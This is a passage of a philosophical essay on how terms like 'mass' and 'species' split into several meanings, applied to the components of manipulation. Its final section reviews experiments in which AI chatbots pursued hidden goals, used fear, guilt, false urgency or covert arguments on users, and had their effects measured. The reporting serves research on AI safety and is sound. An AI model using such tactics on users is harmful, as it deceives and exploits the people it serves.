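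David Papineau raised a different problem for Field, who expects many current scientific terms to turn out indeterminate as well. If "rest mass" partially denotes several quantities that nobody has yet distinguished, Newton's statement about the balance may be true of some and false of others, and Field can no longer call it definitely true. Papineau argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996) that imprecise definitions do not normally make a term's reference indeterminate.

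Whether earlier and later users of a word refer to the same thing may depend on how many similar things there are to refer to, as Norton (2010) suggests in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, it must hold ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Similarly, an inaccurate description can still pick out the right thing if nothing else comes close to fitting it. Norton uses this to resist the historian Thomas Kuhn's claim that Newton and Einstein referred to different things by "mass". But "mass" is a hard case for this approach, because rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal at ordinary speeds.

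Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that a word can refer to different things in different uses. His example was "dephlogisticated air", a phrase used by the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley. Priestley believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and that he had made air with the phlogiston removed. Phlogiston does not exist, so when he used the phrase to mean air without phlogiston, he referred to nothing. When he used it to mean the gas he had collected by heating mercury oxide, he referred to oxygen. On this approach, a merchant reading a balance might have used "heavy" for mass, and a porter carrying a load might have used it for force.

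The philosopher Stathis Psillos objected that Priestley had only one thing in mind, because he believed the gas he had collected *was* air without phlogiston. The same objection applies to the merchant and the porter if each thought the balance measured whatever makes a load hard to carry. Field's account describes such people better because it does not assume a distinction they never made.

If "manipulation" splits, Field's account implies that most of what people have said with the word will still be true. Someone who called the widower's swindler manipulative was right whether the word stands for deception, hidden aims or the use of a weakness. Only cases with just one of these features, such as the truthful but frightening advertisement, would never have had a definite answer as to whether they were manipulation.

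### How rest mass kept the name

Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass alone. Okun wrote in *The Concept of Mass* (1989) that relativity has only one mass, which does not vary with velocity. Brown reported in *On the concept of mass in relativity* (2007) that the use of relativistic mass had been declining for about fifteen years, partly because of arguments in journals and partly because particle physicists did not use it.

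One objection to relativistic mass is that it does not do everything Newton's mass did. If mass is the ratio of force to acceleration, a fast-moving body needs two masses. At 0.6 of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram resists a sideways push as if its mass were 1.25 kilograms (γm), and a push in its direction of motion as if it were 1.95 kilograms (γ³m). *The mass shell of strong-field quantum electrodynamics* (2013) mentions this among Okun's objections and notes that defenders of relativistic mass appeal largely to its convenience in teaching. Relativistic mass has not been completely abandoned, and *What is mass?* still argues that it is the better concept.

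Using "mass" for both invariant mass and relativistic mass has confused even textbook writers. *On the Use of Relativistic Mass in Various Published Works* describes a textbook whose fourth edition said on page 1175 that a particle's mass is the same in all reference frames and on page 1177 that mass varies with speed. The publisher had removed the second usage by the fifth edition.

### When no meaning wins

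Often no single meaning takes over the word. Taylor and Vickers use the term *conceptual fragmentation* when a term widely assumed to have one meaning turns out to have several, none of them privileged, and people use different definitions for different theoretical purposes. "Mass" does not qualify if physicists are right to privilege rest mass.

Chemists use three definitions of "acid". Under Svante Arrhenius's, an acid releases hydrogen ions in water. Under Brønsted and Lowry's, it gives a proton to another substance, and under Lewis's, it accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride is an acid by Lewis's definition but not by Brønsted and Lowry's, because it contains no hydrogen and so has no proton to give. Other terms on Taylor and Vickers's list include "health", "intelligence" and "life".

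They think fragmentation often happens in three steps. First, people try to define a term but find counterexamples to every definition. Even "unmarried man" fails for "bachelor", since it would include the Pope. Next, people stop looking for a perfect definition and judge definitions by their usefulness. Finally, they find that more than one is useful. For example, defining life by the capacity to evolve suits biologists who make artificial organisms, because they can watch for evolution in the laboratory, but a probe searching for life on another planet would not be there long enough to see anything evolve.

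The last step is common because scientists usually adopt a term when they know only a few of the relevant phenomena. They later discover others that are similar but not quite the same, and stretch the old term to cover them.

Taylor and Vickers do not claim that every case follows this route. Weight split because of measurements with clocks and pendulums, not because people gave up on defining it. But they say that anyone who thinks a term has a single meaning should explain where the process stops. For "effectively calculable", it seems to have stopped at the first step, since nobody has found a counterexample to Turing's definition. Taylor and Vickers also expect many more terms to fragment. Their twenty examples are weak evidence for this, because they picked terms that had already fragmented or seemed likely to, and did not count those that stayed whole.

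### When to stop using a word

Taylor and Vickers recommend *selective eliminativism*, which means dropping a fragmented term in some discussions and keeping it in others. They offer two rules of thumb. Other things being equal, the case for dropping a term is stronger

- the more theoretical roles people use it for, because its meaning probably differs between them;
- the more an argument's conclusion depends on it.

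In materials science, "hard" can mean difficult to scratch, dent, break, shape or machine. Engineers can still use the word in conversation, but when they need to distinguish these properties, it is too vague and people may take it to mean different things.

Defining a word may not prevent disputes over it. The philosopher Mathias Frisch argued in 2005 that classical electrodynamics, the standard pre-quantum theory of electricity and magnetism, is inconsistent, and Gordon Belot disagreed. According to Taylor and Vickers, the two men had slightly different versions of the theory in mind, one consistent and the other not. Frisch had explained what he meant by "theory", but critics still told him he was wrong. Taylor and Vickers conclude that both sides should have avoided the name and listed the claims they had in mind.

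People who find that a word has split have at least four options:

- *Drop it.* Physicists no longer speak of the "force" of a moving body. They calculate its momentum and its kinetic energy.
- *Keep it for one component.* "Mass" now usually means rest mass, and "weight" has officially meant a force since 1901.
- *Keep it as an umbrella term.* Many psychologists use "intelligence" as a general heading for several abilities, including social awareness and whatever IQ tests measure.
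- *Add subscripts or prefixes.* Some philosophers of biology have proposed replacing "species" with "biospecies", "ecospecies" and "phylospecies".

Subscripts can also show whether a dispute is merely verbal, a method the philosopher David Chalmers described in 2011. Suppose two people disagree about whether chess is a sport. "Sport₁" could mean a competitive activity that requires physical skill, and "sport₂" any competitive activity. If both people agree that chess is a sport₂ but not a sport₁, and can find nothing else to disagree about, their dispute was only about the word.

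Splitting a word often leaves some disagreement unresolved. Separate labels for mv and mv² would have ended the argument over 's Gravesande's clay, but not the one over Descartes's claim that the total of mv never changes. In the COMPAS dispute, separate labels for the two kinds of fairness would not have settled which kind a court owes defendants. Splitting moral words may often leave a disagreement of this kind. Two people could agree that an advertisement exploits fear and contains no lies, yet disagree about whether anything is wrong with it.

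### Why some biologists keep "species"

Biologists and philosophers have split "species" into more than thirty concepts, according to Conix and Chi (2020) in *Against Natural Kind Eliminativism*. One definition groups organisms that can interbreed and produce fertile offspring, and another groups them by common descent. The first does not apply to organisms that reproduce only asexually, so biologists who study those need the second or a similar one. But biologists cannot discard the first, because interbreeding has shaped the evolution of many other organisms.

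In 1992 the philosopher Marc Ereshefsky argued for eliminating the word "species" because it did not help biologists communicate, but by 2010 he had changed his mind. Students learn the word in their first biology lessons, and field guides and laws depend on it, so he saw no pressing need to remove it as long as biologists were careful. Taylor and Vickers doubt that care is enough, given what happened to Frisch. They would keep the word in field guides but avoid it in arguments that depend on its definition. For example, if a survey of one forest counts species by descent and a survey of another counts them by interbreeding, a difference between the totals does not show that one forest has more diverse wildlife.

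Ingo Brigandt defended the word more strongly in 2003, arguing that it helps biologists investigate. Conix and Chi develop this idea, arguing that a loose term can help researchers start studying phenomena that seem related before anyone knows whether they are. Early geneticists, for example, had no general theory of how organisms develop. They identified genes by their visible effects and used mutations to interfere with development and learn how it worked. Geneticists later found, partly by using the word "gene", that it covered several things. The philosopher Fiona Cowie suggests that competition between these notions of the gene led to discoveries, and that dropping any of them early would have held biology back, though she admits this is speculative.

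Conix and Chi's main example is the philosophers' term "natural kind", a category that reflects real divisions in the world. Ian Hacking had challenged readers to delete the term from any useful discussion of science and see whether the discussion improved. Conix and Chi do not dispute that the term contributes nothing to theory, but they use publication data to argue that it holds together a community of researchers. Such data can show that people work on a common topic, but not that they would have learned less under several narrower headings.

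Taylor and Vickers think that dropping a term unnecessarily does little harm beyond making some phrases longer. This seems too optimistic for a word that the public also uses. People who complain that a salesman manipulated them may not know whether he exploited a weakness or hid his aim, and a complaints form that offered only technical categories might put them off. Researchers who replaced "manipulation" with the four candidate components might also overlook a fifth, because they would have no general word to prompt them to look for it.

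Keeping the old word has drawbacks too. If a developer measures how often a chatbot lies and reports that it "rarely manipulates users", readers may wrongly conclude that it does not exploit users' fears. The developer could avoid this by stating how often the chatbot lied, even if the report's title still contained the word "manipulation".

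## What are the candidate parts of manipulation?

Suppose Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of good arguments. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk or play on something she fears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, lists these among ten tactics. People could reasonably call any of the ten manipulation, but none of the four candidate components is obviously present in all of them. Nagging, for example, doesn't deceive Tonya as exaggeration does, and she would almost certainly notice it.

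Comparing the components requires a separate definition of each one, and examples that involve the other three as little as possible.

### Bypassing reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in Klenk (2021), *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that does not "sufficiently" involve the target's powers of reflection and deliberation. The less it involves them, the more manipulative it is. This explains why manipulation seems so different from rational persuasion, in which one person gives another reasons to think about. But an influence can fail to engage deliberation either by skipping it or by making the target deliberate badly.

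In the clearest example of skipping deliberation, which is imaginary, a cinema flashes the words "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys more Coke. Noggle doubts that subliminal advertising works like this, but if it did, it would plainly be manipulation. Hardly anything else skips deliberation so completely, and none of Irving's tactics does.

Some manipulators depend on their targets' reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes scripture to win over religious voters. His plan works only if the voters infer that he shares their beliefs and treat this as a reason to vote for him.

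Corrupted deliberation is more common, and Gorin gives two kinds of example. In one, a man who does not want to see a play makes his companion worry that the stove is on, knowing she has a compulsion to check it. She had decided to go to the theatre, but turns back. In the other, a doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to stop demanding an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than the equally true fact that 90% do, and she refuses it. The man creates an anxiety that interferes with his companion's judgement, whereas the doctor only takes advantage of a bias his patient already had.

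Gorin's main example is meant to show that manipulators need not corrupt deliberation either. Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God his life would have no meaning and he no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents the best arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James has given him only good arguments, and Jacques has reasoned well from his own beliefs. In an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle called this a significant challenge to the claim that manipulation always bypasses reason, if James really does manipulate Jacques.

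Gorin considers the reply that the purpose of reasoning might be to respond to the reasons people really have. Jacques had no good reason to die, whatever he believed, so on this view James did interfere with his reasoning. But then anyone judging whether an influence had corrupted a person's deliberation would need to know what the person really had reason to do, as well as how they deliberated. Noggle raises a similar problem for the philosopher Massimo Renzo, who holds that manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. Philosophers recognise several sorts of reasons, including moral and self-interested ones, and it is unclear which sort Renzo's account needs.

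An objection from the opposite direction is that many influences do little to engage deliberation, yet nobody minds them. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, mentions smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. Smart clothes are poor evidence of how someone will do the job, but wearing them to an interview is normal and sensible. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, and these pictures are not obviously manipulative either.

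Defenders of the definition could answer that appeals to emotion sometimes engage reason, since fear of lung disease is an appropriate response to smoking. Noggle points out that they would then have to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is close to the question they began with. Sunstein's "sufficiently" has the same weakness because, as Klenk argues, it relies on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate. By 2025 Sunstein doubted that a precise definition could capture the everyday concept.

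It is therefore fairly clear whether an influence skips deliberation, but few do. Many influences corrupt deliberation, but people who disagree about what good deliberation is will also disagree about which influences those are.

### Exploiting vulnerabilities

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". This definition combines two of the candidate parts, and the part about vulnerabilities can be considered separately. The vulnerabilities covered are people's fears, hopes and desires, their material circumstances, and the unreliable mental shortcuts that psychologists call cognitive biases.

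This component explains why people worry about the collection of personal data even when nobody lies to them. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. A company that targeted advertisements this way could sell more to unhappy teenagers even if every advertisement were accurate.

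In another of Gorin's examples, which Klenk quotes, a man exploits a colleague's weakness without lying or hiding his intentions. The two are competing for a promotion, and she is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness. During a stressful period she gives in, her work suffers, and he gets the job.

Her weakness is personal, but the doctor's patient was misled by a bias that most people share. Susser and colleagues count exploiting either kind of weakness as manipulation. They think a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it takes advantage of a general tendency without customers noticing. On their account, personal weaknesses matter mainly because digital surveillance now makes them easy to find.

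If using shared biases counts as manipulation, manipulation may seem unavoidable, because the doctor has to mention either survival or death first and the cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Noggle replies that everyone is exposed to some accidental influences, but this does not by itself justify using such influences on purpose. He compares this to a crowded underground train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

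Deliberate use of a bias is not always exploitation. Gorin describes a doctor who presents information in a way that helps a severely depressed patient make the choice she herself thinks best, but finds hard to make while depressed. The bias is the same one that led the 90-year-old to refuse treatment. One way to distinguish the two cases is that an influencer exploits a susceptibility only when they use it to move someone away from what that person would choose on reflection. By this standard, the depressed patient's doctor used the bias without exploiting it, while the 90-year-old's doctor did exploit it, because she wanted any treatment that might prolong her life.

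This test works for both shared biases and personal weaknesses. Its drawback is that a cafeteria would not be exploiting customers who wanted to eat more healthily. Susser and colleagues would still call the arrangement manipulative, since they hold that people can be manipulated towards goals they have chosen themselves. They would presumably have to base this on the influence being hidden.

Exploiting vulnerabilities is, by itself, both too broad and too narrow to define manipulation. A lender who openly offers an expensive loan to someone desperate for money takes advantage of a weakness in their circumstances, but many people would call this exploitation rather than manipulation. And a liar can manipulate someone who has no particular weakness. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow dealt with the second problem by defining manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a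 supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases, but it does not explain what the two methods have in common.

### Covert influence

Susser and colleagues regard secrecy as the defining feature of manipulation. An influence is hidden, in their sense, if people "aren't consciously aware of" it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand their decision. This explains why people feel played when they discover that someone has manipulated them. It also separates manipulation from persuasion and from coercion, such as armed robbery, because people who are persuaded or coerced usually know what is influencing them.

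James is a nearly pure example of covert influence, because he hides his aim but gives Jacques good arguments. If he had begun by saying that he wanted the inheritance, his behaviour would still have been appalling, but it would have looked much less like manipulation. This suggests that James's secrecy makes the case seem manipulative, rather than any fault in Jacques's reasoning.

The example also shows that an influencer can hide their intentions alone or the influence as well. Jacques knows that James is trying to change his mind, but he does not know why. The cinema audience does not know that anyone is influencing them. Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulators must hide their intentions, though not necessarily the influence itself. Noggle replies that a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither.

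The main test case is a guilt trip that the philosopher Anne Barnhill described in 2014. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should feel guilty. She cancels the trip. Klenk uses the case to argue that manipulation is only sometimes hidden, since Mike's aim and method are both obvious.

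Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases the influencer has tried to hide the strategy and failed. The attempt is manipulative, but strictly speaking it succeeds as manipulation only if the target is unaware of it. They reason that people who know someone is trying to influence them can take this into account like any other fact.

This reply does not fit Mike, who does not try to hide anything. It may also overestimate how much awareness weakens an influence. Knowing that a shop uses a countdown clock to hurry customers probably helps them ignore it. But Janice could understand exactly what her father is doing and feel just as guilty, and knowing what her rival wants does not rid the recovering alcoholic of her craving.

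Klenk also argues, without relying on guilt trips, that whether someone is manipulating should depend on what that person does. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues would think if they saw him in the more expensive model. If manipulation must be hidden, whether the salesman is manipulating depends on whether the buyer sees through him. Klenk adds that making it depend on the buyer could shift blame to victims who might have noticed the trick, and could encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

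This argument seems weaker than the guilt trip. "Persuade" and "deceive" also describe successes that depend partly on the other person, and nobody concludes from this that victims of deception are to blame for believing a lie. A defender could also say that manipulation requires only an attempt to hide the influence. Klenk accepts that this would solve the problem about the salesman. The guilt trip would still be a problem, because Mike does not try to hide his influence.

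Anyone who insists that manipulation is always hidden must therefore deny that Mike manipulates Janice. That is possible, but it gives up part of the word's ordinary meaning. As Klenk acknowledges, accepting the case means finding another way to distinguish manipulation from coercion. He looks for one property shared by all kinds of manipulation, and proposes that manipulators do not care whether their methods reveal reasons to the target.

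### Deception

The standard narrow definition of deception, intentionally causing a false belief, covers many classic cases of manipulation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago leads Othello to believe that his wife is unfaithful. Susser and colleagues give an everyday example that involves no obvious weakness. Someone who wants their partner to clean the house falsely says that their mother is coming to visit, and the partner makes a sensible decision based on that false belief.

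The definition concerns the belief, not the words, so people can deceive others without saying anything false. For example, a landlord might say that no tenant has ever complained about noise in a flat, when nobody has ever lived there. Cohen gives other examples of misleading with the truth, such as presenting evidence of correlation as though it showed causation.

Leaving things out is a harder case. Suppose a financial adviser lists the real advantages of a fund but does not mention its fees or his commission. He deceives his client if he intends the client to conclude that there are no fees and the client does. But a client who never thinks about fees is ignorant of them without having a false belief about them. Klenk also describes a broader sense of deception, which includes leaving people with no idea, or a false idea, of one's intentions. In that sense the adviser deceives his client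 either way, and anyone who influences people covertly deceives them too.

Many manipulators deceive nobody in the narrow sense of causing false beliefs. A teenager may nag for a phone, for example, or friends may press someone to smoke. Some philosophers respond by broadening deception into trickery. In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. On this account, Mike manipulates Janice if he tries to make her feel guiltier than she should, even if he thinks her guilt is appropriate. The account still has trouble explaining nagging, which may wear people down without changing what they believe or feel about the phone.

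It is also doubtful that all deception is manipulation. Someone who lies about their age out of vanity may be deceiving others without trying to influence what they do. In games, players expect one another to bluff, and Noggle thinks such trickery is not wrong at all.

Philosophers disagree about whether plain lies that do steer decisions, such as the one about the mother's visit, are manipulation. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, while Sapir Handelman places outright lying at the edge of manipulation, alongside coercion and rational persuasion. Such a lie may seem less manipulative because the listener reasons normally from a false premise. But people may also say "lied to" instead of "manipulated" simply because it is more informative, so their word choice is weak evidence that lying and manipulation are different.

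### What the four components leave out

Pressure is the most obvious omission. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that she needs it but takes it to keep on good terms with him. The doctor has made refusing unpleasant, though not so unpleasant that she has no real choice. He has not lied or hidden anything, and she understands her options. Nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail work in much the same way.

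Rudinow thought pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. If he was right, manipulative pressure is a way of exploiting vulnerabilities and needs no component of its own. But wanting to stay on good terms with one's doctor, or to keep a friend, is hardly a weakness. Treating every attachment as a vulnerability would remove most of the difference between exploiting people and having relationships with them.

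Intention is also missing, although the definition of deception already includes it. A philosophy lecturer who gave Jacques the same arguments James did, without knowing or caring about the inheritance, would not be manipulating him. Yet manipulators may not need a fully conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem to be a manipulative way to make them feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how you get them to do it.

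Software makes it more pressing to decide whether manipulation requires intention. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever makes people use a platform more. It might arrive at methods that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them, though neither the algorithm nor its designers intended this. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, that the algorithm doesn't manipulate, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. One could also blame the designers for not taking enough care. Whether intention is required also affects what developers measure. If deception requires intention, a test that counts users' false beliefs measures only the effects of deception.

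Harm to the target is probably not a necessary part of manipulation. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan uses the example of Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to whitewash a fence for him, and even pay him for the chance, by pretending to enjoy it. She thinks this does no harm and says it might be considered benign manipulation. Susser and colleagues, however, hold that even manipulation that makes someone healthier or richer damages their autonomy, or ability to make their own decisions. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so whether an online technology reduces autonomy has to be tested empirically. Including a loss of autonomy in the definition of manipulation would settle this question before anyone had done the tests.

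People's expectations may also matter. In his 2025 book, Cohen lists several features that make an influence more manipulative, though none is essential. They include the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and departures from what people would expect in the situation. Expectation helps to explain the interview suit, since employers expect applicants to dress up and can allow for it.

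### Five cases compared

The table applies the four components to five cases. In the guilt trip, Mike means what he says. In the subliminal case, the image works as people imagine it does. The plain lie is the one about the mother's visit, and the listener thinks carefully before acting on it. The selective truths come from the adviser who hides his commission. In the last case, a casino manager offers free chips to a man he knows is a compulsive gambler and tells him the aim is to get him playing again.

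| Case | Bypasses reason | Exploits a vulnerability | Covert | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open guilt trip | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
| Subliminal image | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Plain lie to a careful listener | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selective truths with a hidden aim | No | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Openly targeting a compulsive gambler | Disputed | Yes | No | No |

Whether guilt and compulsion bypass reason is disputed, because they may overpower deliberation without skipping it. The lie and the selective truths only give the listener poor information to deliberate with. If that counted as bypassing reason, "bypasses reason" would apply to almost any influence that leads people astray and would no longer be distinct from deception. The guilt trip exploits a vulnerability only if Janice's concern for her parents is a weakness, and the subliminal image does so only if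 a quirk of perception that everyone shares can be a vulnerability.

Three pairs of components come apart in both directions:

- *Deception and bypassing reason.* The subliminal image skips deliberation without causing a false belief, and the lie causes a false belief without skipping deliberation.
- *Deception and exploiting vulnerabilities.* The casino manager exploits a compulsion without deceiving anyone, and the lie deceives someone without exploiting any special weakness.
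- *Covert influence and exploiting vulnerabilities.* The casino manager is open about exploiting the compulsion, and the adviser hides his aim from a client who has no special weakness.

Influence can be covert without being deceptive. The subliminal image, for example, is hidden but causes no false belief. But successful deception always involves hiding something. Even a magician who announces that he is about to fool the audience has to hide how he does it. A perfect test for hidden influence would therefore detect every successful deception, along with some influence that even a perfect test for deception would miss. In Klenk's broader sense of "deception", the two would be a single component.

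Influence can clearly be covert without bypassing reason, as the lie shows, but none of the five cases is a clear example of influence that bypasses reason openly. A cinema could in principle provide one by announcing its subliminal images before the film. If the images still worked, they would bypass viewers' deliberation even though everyone knew the aim and the method.

The last pair, bypassing reason and exploiting vulnerabilities, depends most on definitions. A lender can exploit a vulnerability without bypassing reason, as when a desperate borrower thinks hard before accepting an expensive loan. Bypassing reason without exploiting a vulnerability is possible only if universal human quirks do not count as vulnerabilities, since otherwise any influence that skips deliberation presumably exploits one.

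None of the five cases has all four components, so none would be manipulation if manipulation required all four. It is unclear whether the guilt trip has any of them, yet Barnhill, Klenk and many ordinary speakers call it manipulative. They may be counting Janice's concern for her parents as a vulnerability, or they may be responding to the pressure Mike puts on her, which has no column in the table.

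## Do the parts of manipulation come apart when they are measured?

Imagined cases can show that two components of manipulation can occur separately, but not how often they do in practice. Since 2025, several research groups have measured persuasion and manipulation by AI systems in experiments with thousands of people. Their clearest results concern how often a system uses manipulative tactics (*propensity*) and how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result (*efficacy*). Most of the groups did not set out to compare bypassing reason, exploiting vulnerabilities, covert influence and deception.

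### Do more tactics mean more influence?

A team from Google DeepMind measured both quantities in the company's model Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and then gave their view again. They might say, for example, how they would divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

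- *Explicit steering*: participants chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- *Non-explicit steering*: the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- *Control*: participants read cards that argued for one side.

The eight cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of people, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, casting doubt on the participant's perception, and casting doubt on their sources of information. A second language model searched the public-policy conversations for these cues and found at least one in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

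The extra cues had little effect on people's policy views. In the table, "changed sides" covers participants who first opposed the position that the model or the cards favoured and ended up supporting it. "Strengthened" covers those who began neutral or in favour and moved at least halfway to full agreement.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
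| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |

In public policy, neither difference between explicit and non-explicit steering is statistically significant. For changing sides, a rough calculation from the number of participants gives a range for the true difference from 3 points in favour of non-explicit steering to 9 points in favour of explicit steering. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from the extra cues, but not a modest one.

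Explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering at strengthening views on finance, and at both strengthening and changing views on health. Non-explicit steering strengthened views on health less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have made it less engaging on health, and that the health cards may have been unusually convincing. The two kinds of steering never differed significantly in what participants did afterwards, such as signing a petition or investing part of their bonus. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether extra cues explain the exceptions.

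Some cues were associated with success and others with failure. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the model maligned a group or cast doubt on their sources. These correlations are weak evidence of what the cues do. The researchers did not correct them for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance, and they revised the results after finding an error in their data filtering. A model might also appeal to guilt only after a participant has resisted its other arguments, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure even if it helped a little.

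The cue counts are uncertain too. The model that counted them was right on about 95% of clear examples, but only 57% of a harder set. On a small sample of hard cases, experts and laypeople agreed no better than chance. If people cannot agree on whether a response appeals to fear, it will be hard to tell whether appeals to fear vary independently of anything else.

Efficacy in these experiments also includes the effects of honest persuasion, so a participant who changed sides because of a sound argument counts the same as one whom the model frightened into it. Even so, the policy results show that a model can use manipulative cues more than three times as often without a comparable rise in its influence.

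### Does hiding the aim make a difference?

Both versions of Gemini had hidden goals, so the DeepMind experiments cannot show how much hiding the goals contributed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert with open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they instructed some participants' chatbots to use any natural opening in a conversation to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

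Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale made up of three questions, the covert chatbot's effect was small but just significant, at 0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The two conditions differed in much more than secrecy, so the results don't establish that hidden influence is weaker than open influence. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the relevant text had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and was an aside in a conversation about something else. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately,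 while the effect of covert arguments might have had weeks to fade.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among participants whom the covert arguments reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open effect. A side experiment suggests that a focused conversation matters a great deal. The team paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of covert argument about basic income. Its instructions resembled the covert ones, but people spent a whole conversation on the subject.

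To isolate covertness, researchers would have to give all participants the same arguments and tell only half of them about the aim. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) came closer in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some participants used an interface that flagged manipulative passages, named the tactics and revealed the hidden incentive. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface.

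This suggests that secrecy contributes to the effect, as philosophers who define manipulation as covert influence would expect. But the interface also explained how each tactic works, and repeated warnings may have made people distrust everything the chatbot said. A notice that revealed only the aim would better isolate the effect of secrecy.

The effect of a notice may also depend on what it reveals. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. Labels attributing a message to an AI system or a human expert did not change how persuasive it was, although most people believed the labels. Learning who wrote a message may therefore protect people much less than learning what its author wants. If so, researchers may need to divide covert influence itself according to whether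 the author, the aim or the method is hidden.

### Are false claims more persuasive?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes AI systems persuasive. Almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

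The more persuasive methods also tended to produce more falsehoods. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78% under other instructions. This pattern alone does not show that the falsehoods made the methods more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling another model to make information up. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Across all the data, after allowing for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasiveness. Falsehoods seem to be mostly a by-product of making many claims. Training can also change accuracy alone. Models trained to imitate successful conversations became about 5 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

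This is good evidence that inaccuracy and persuasiveness are separable, although a rise of 2.5 points is small and we can't infer much from it about a model that lies constantly. It is weaker evidence about deception, because a model can also make false claims by mistake.

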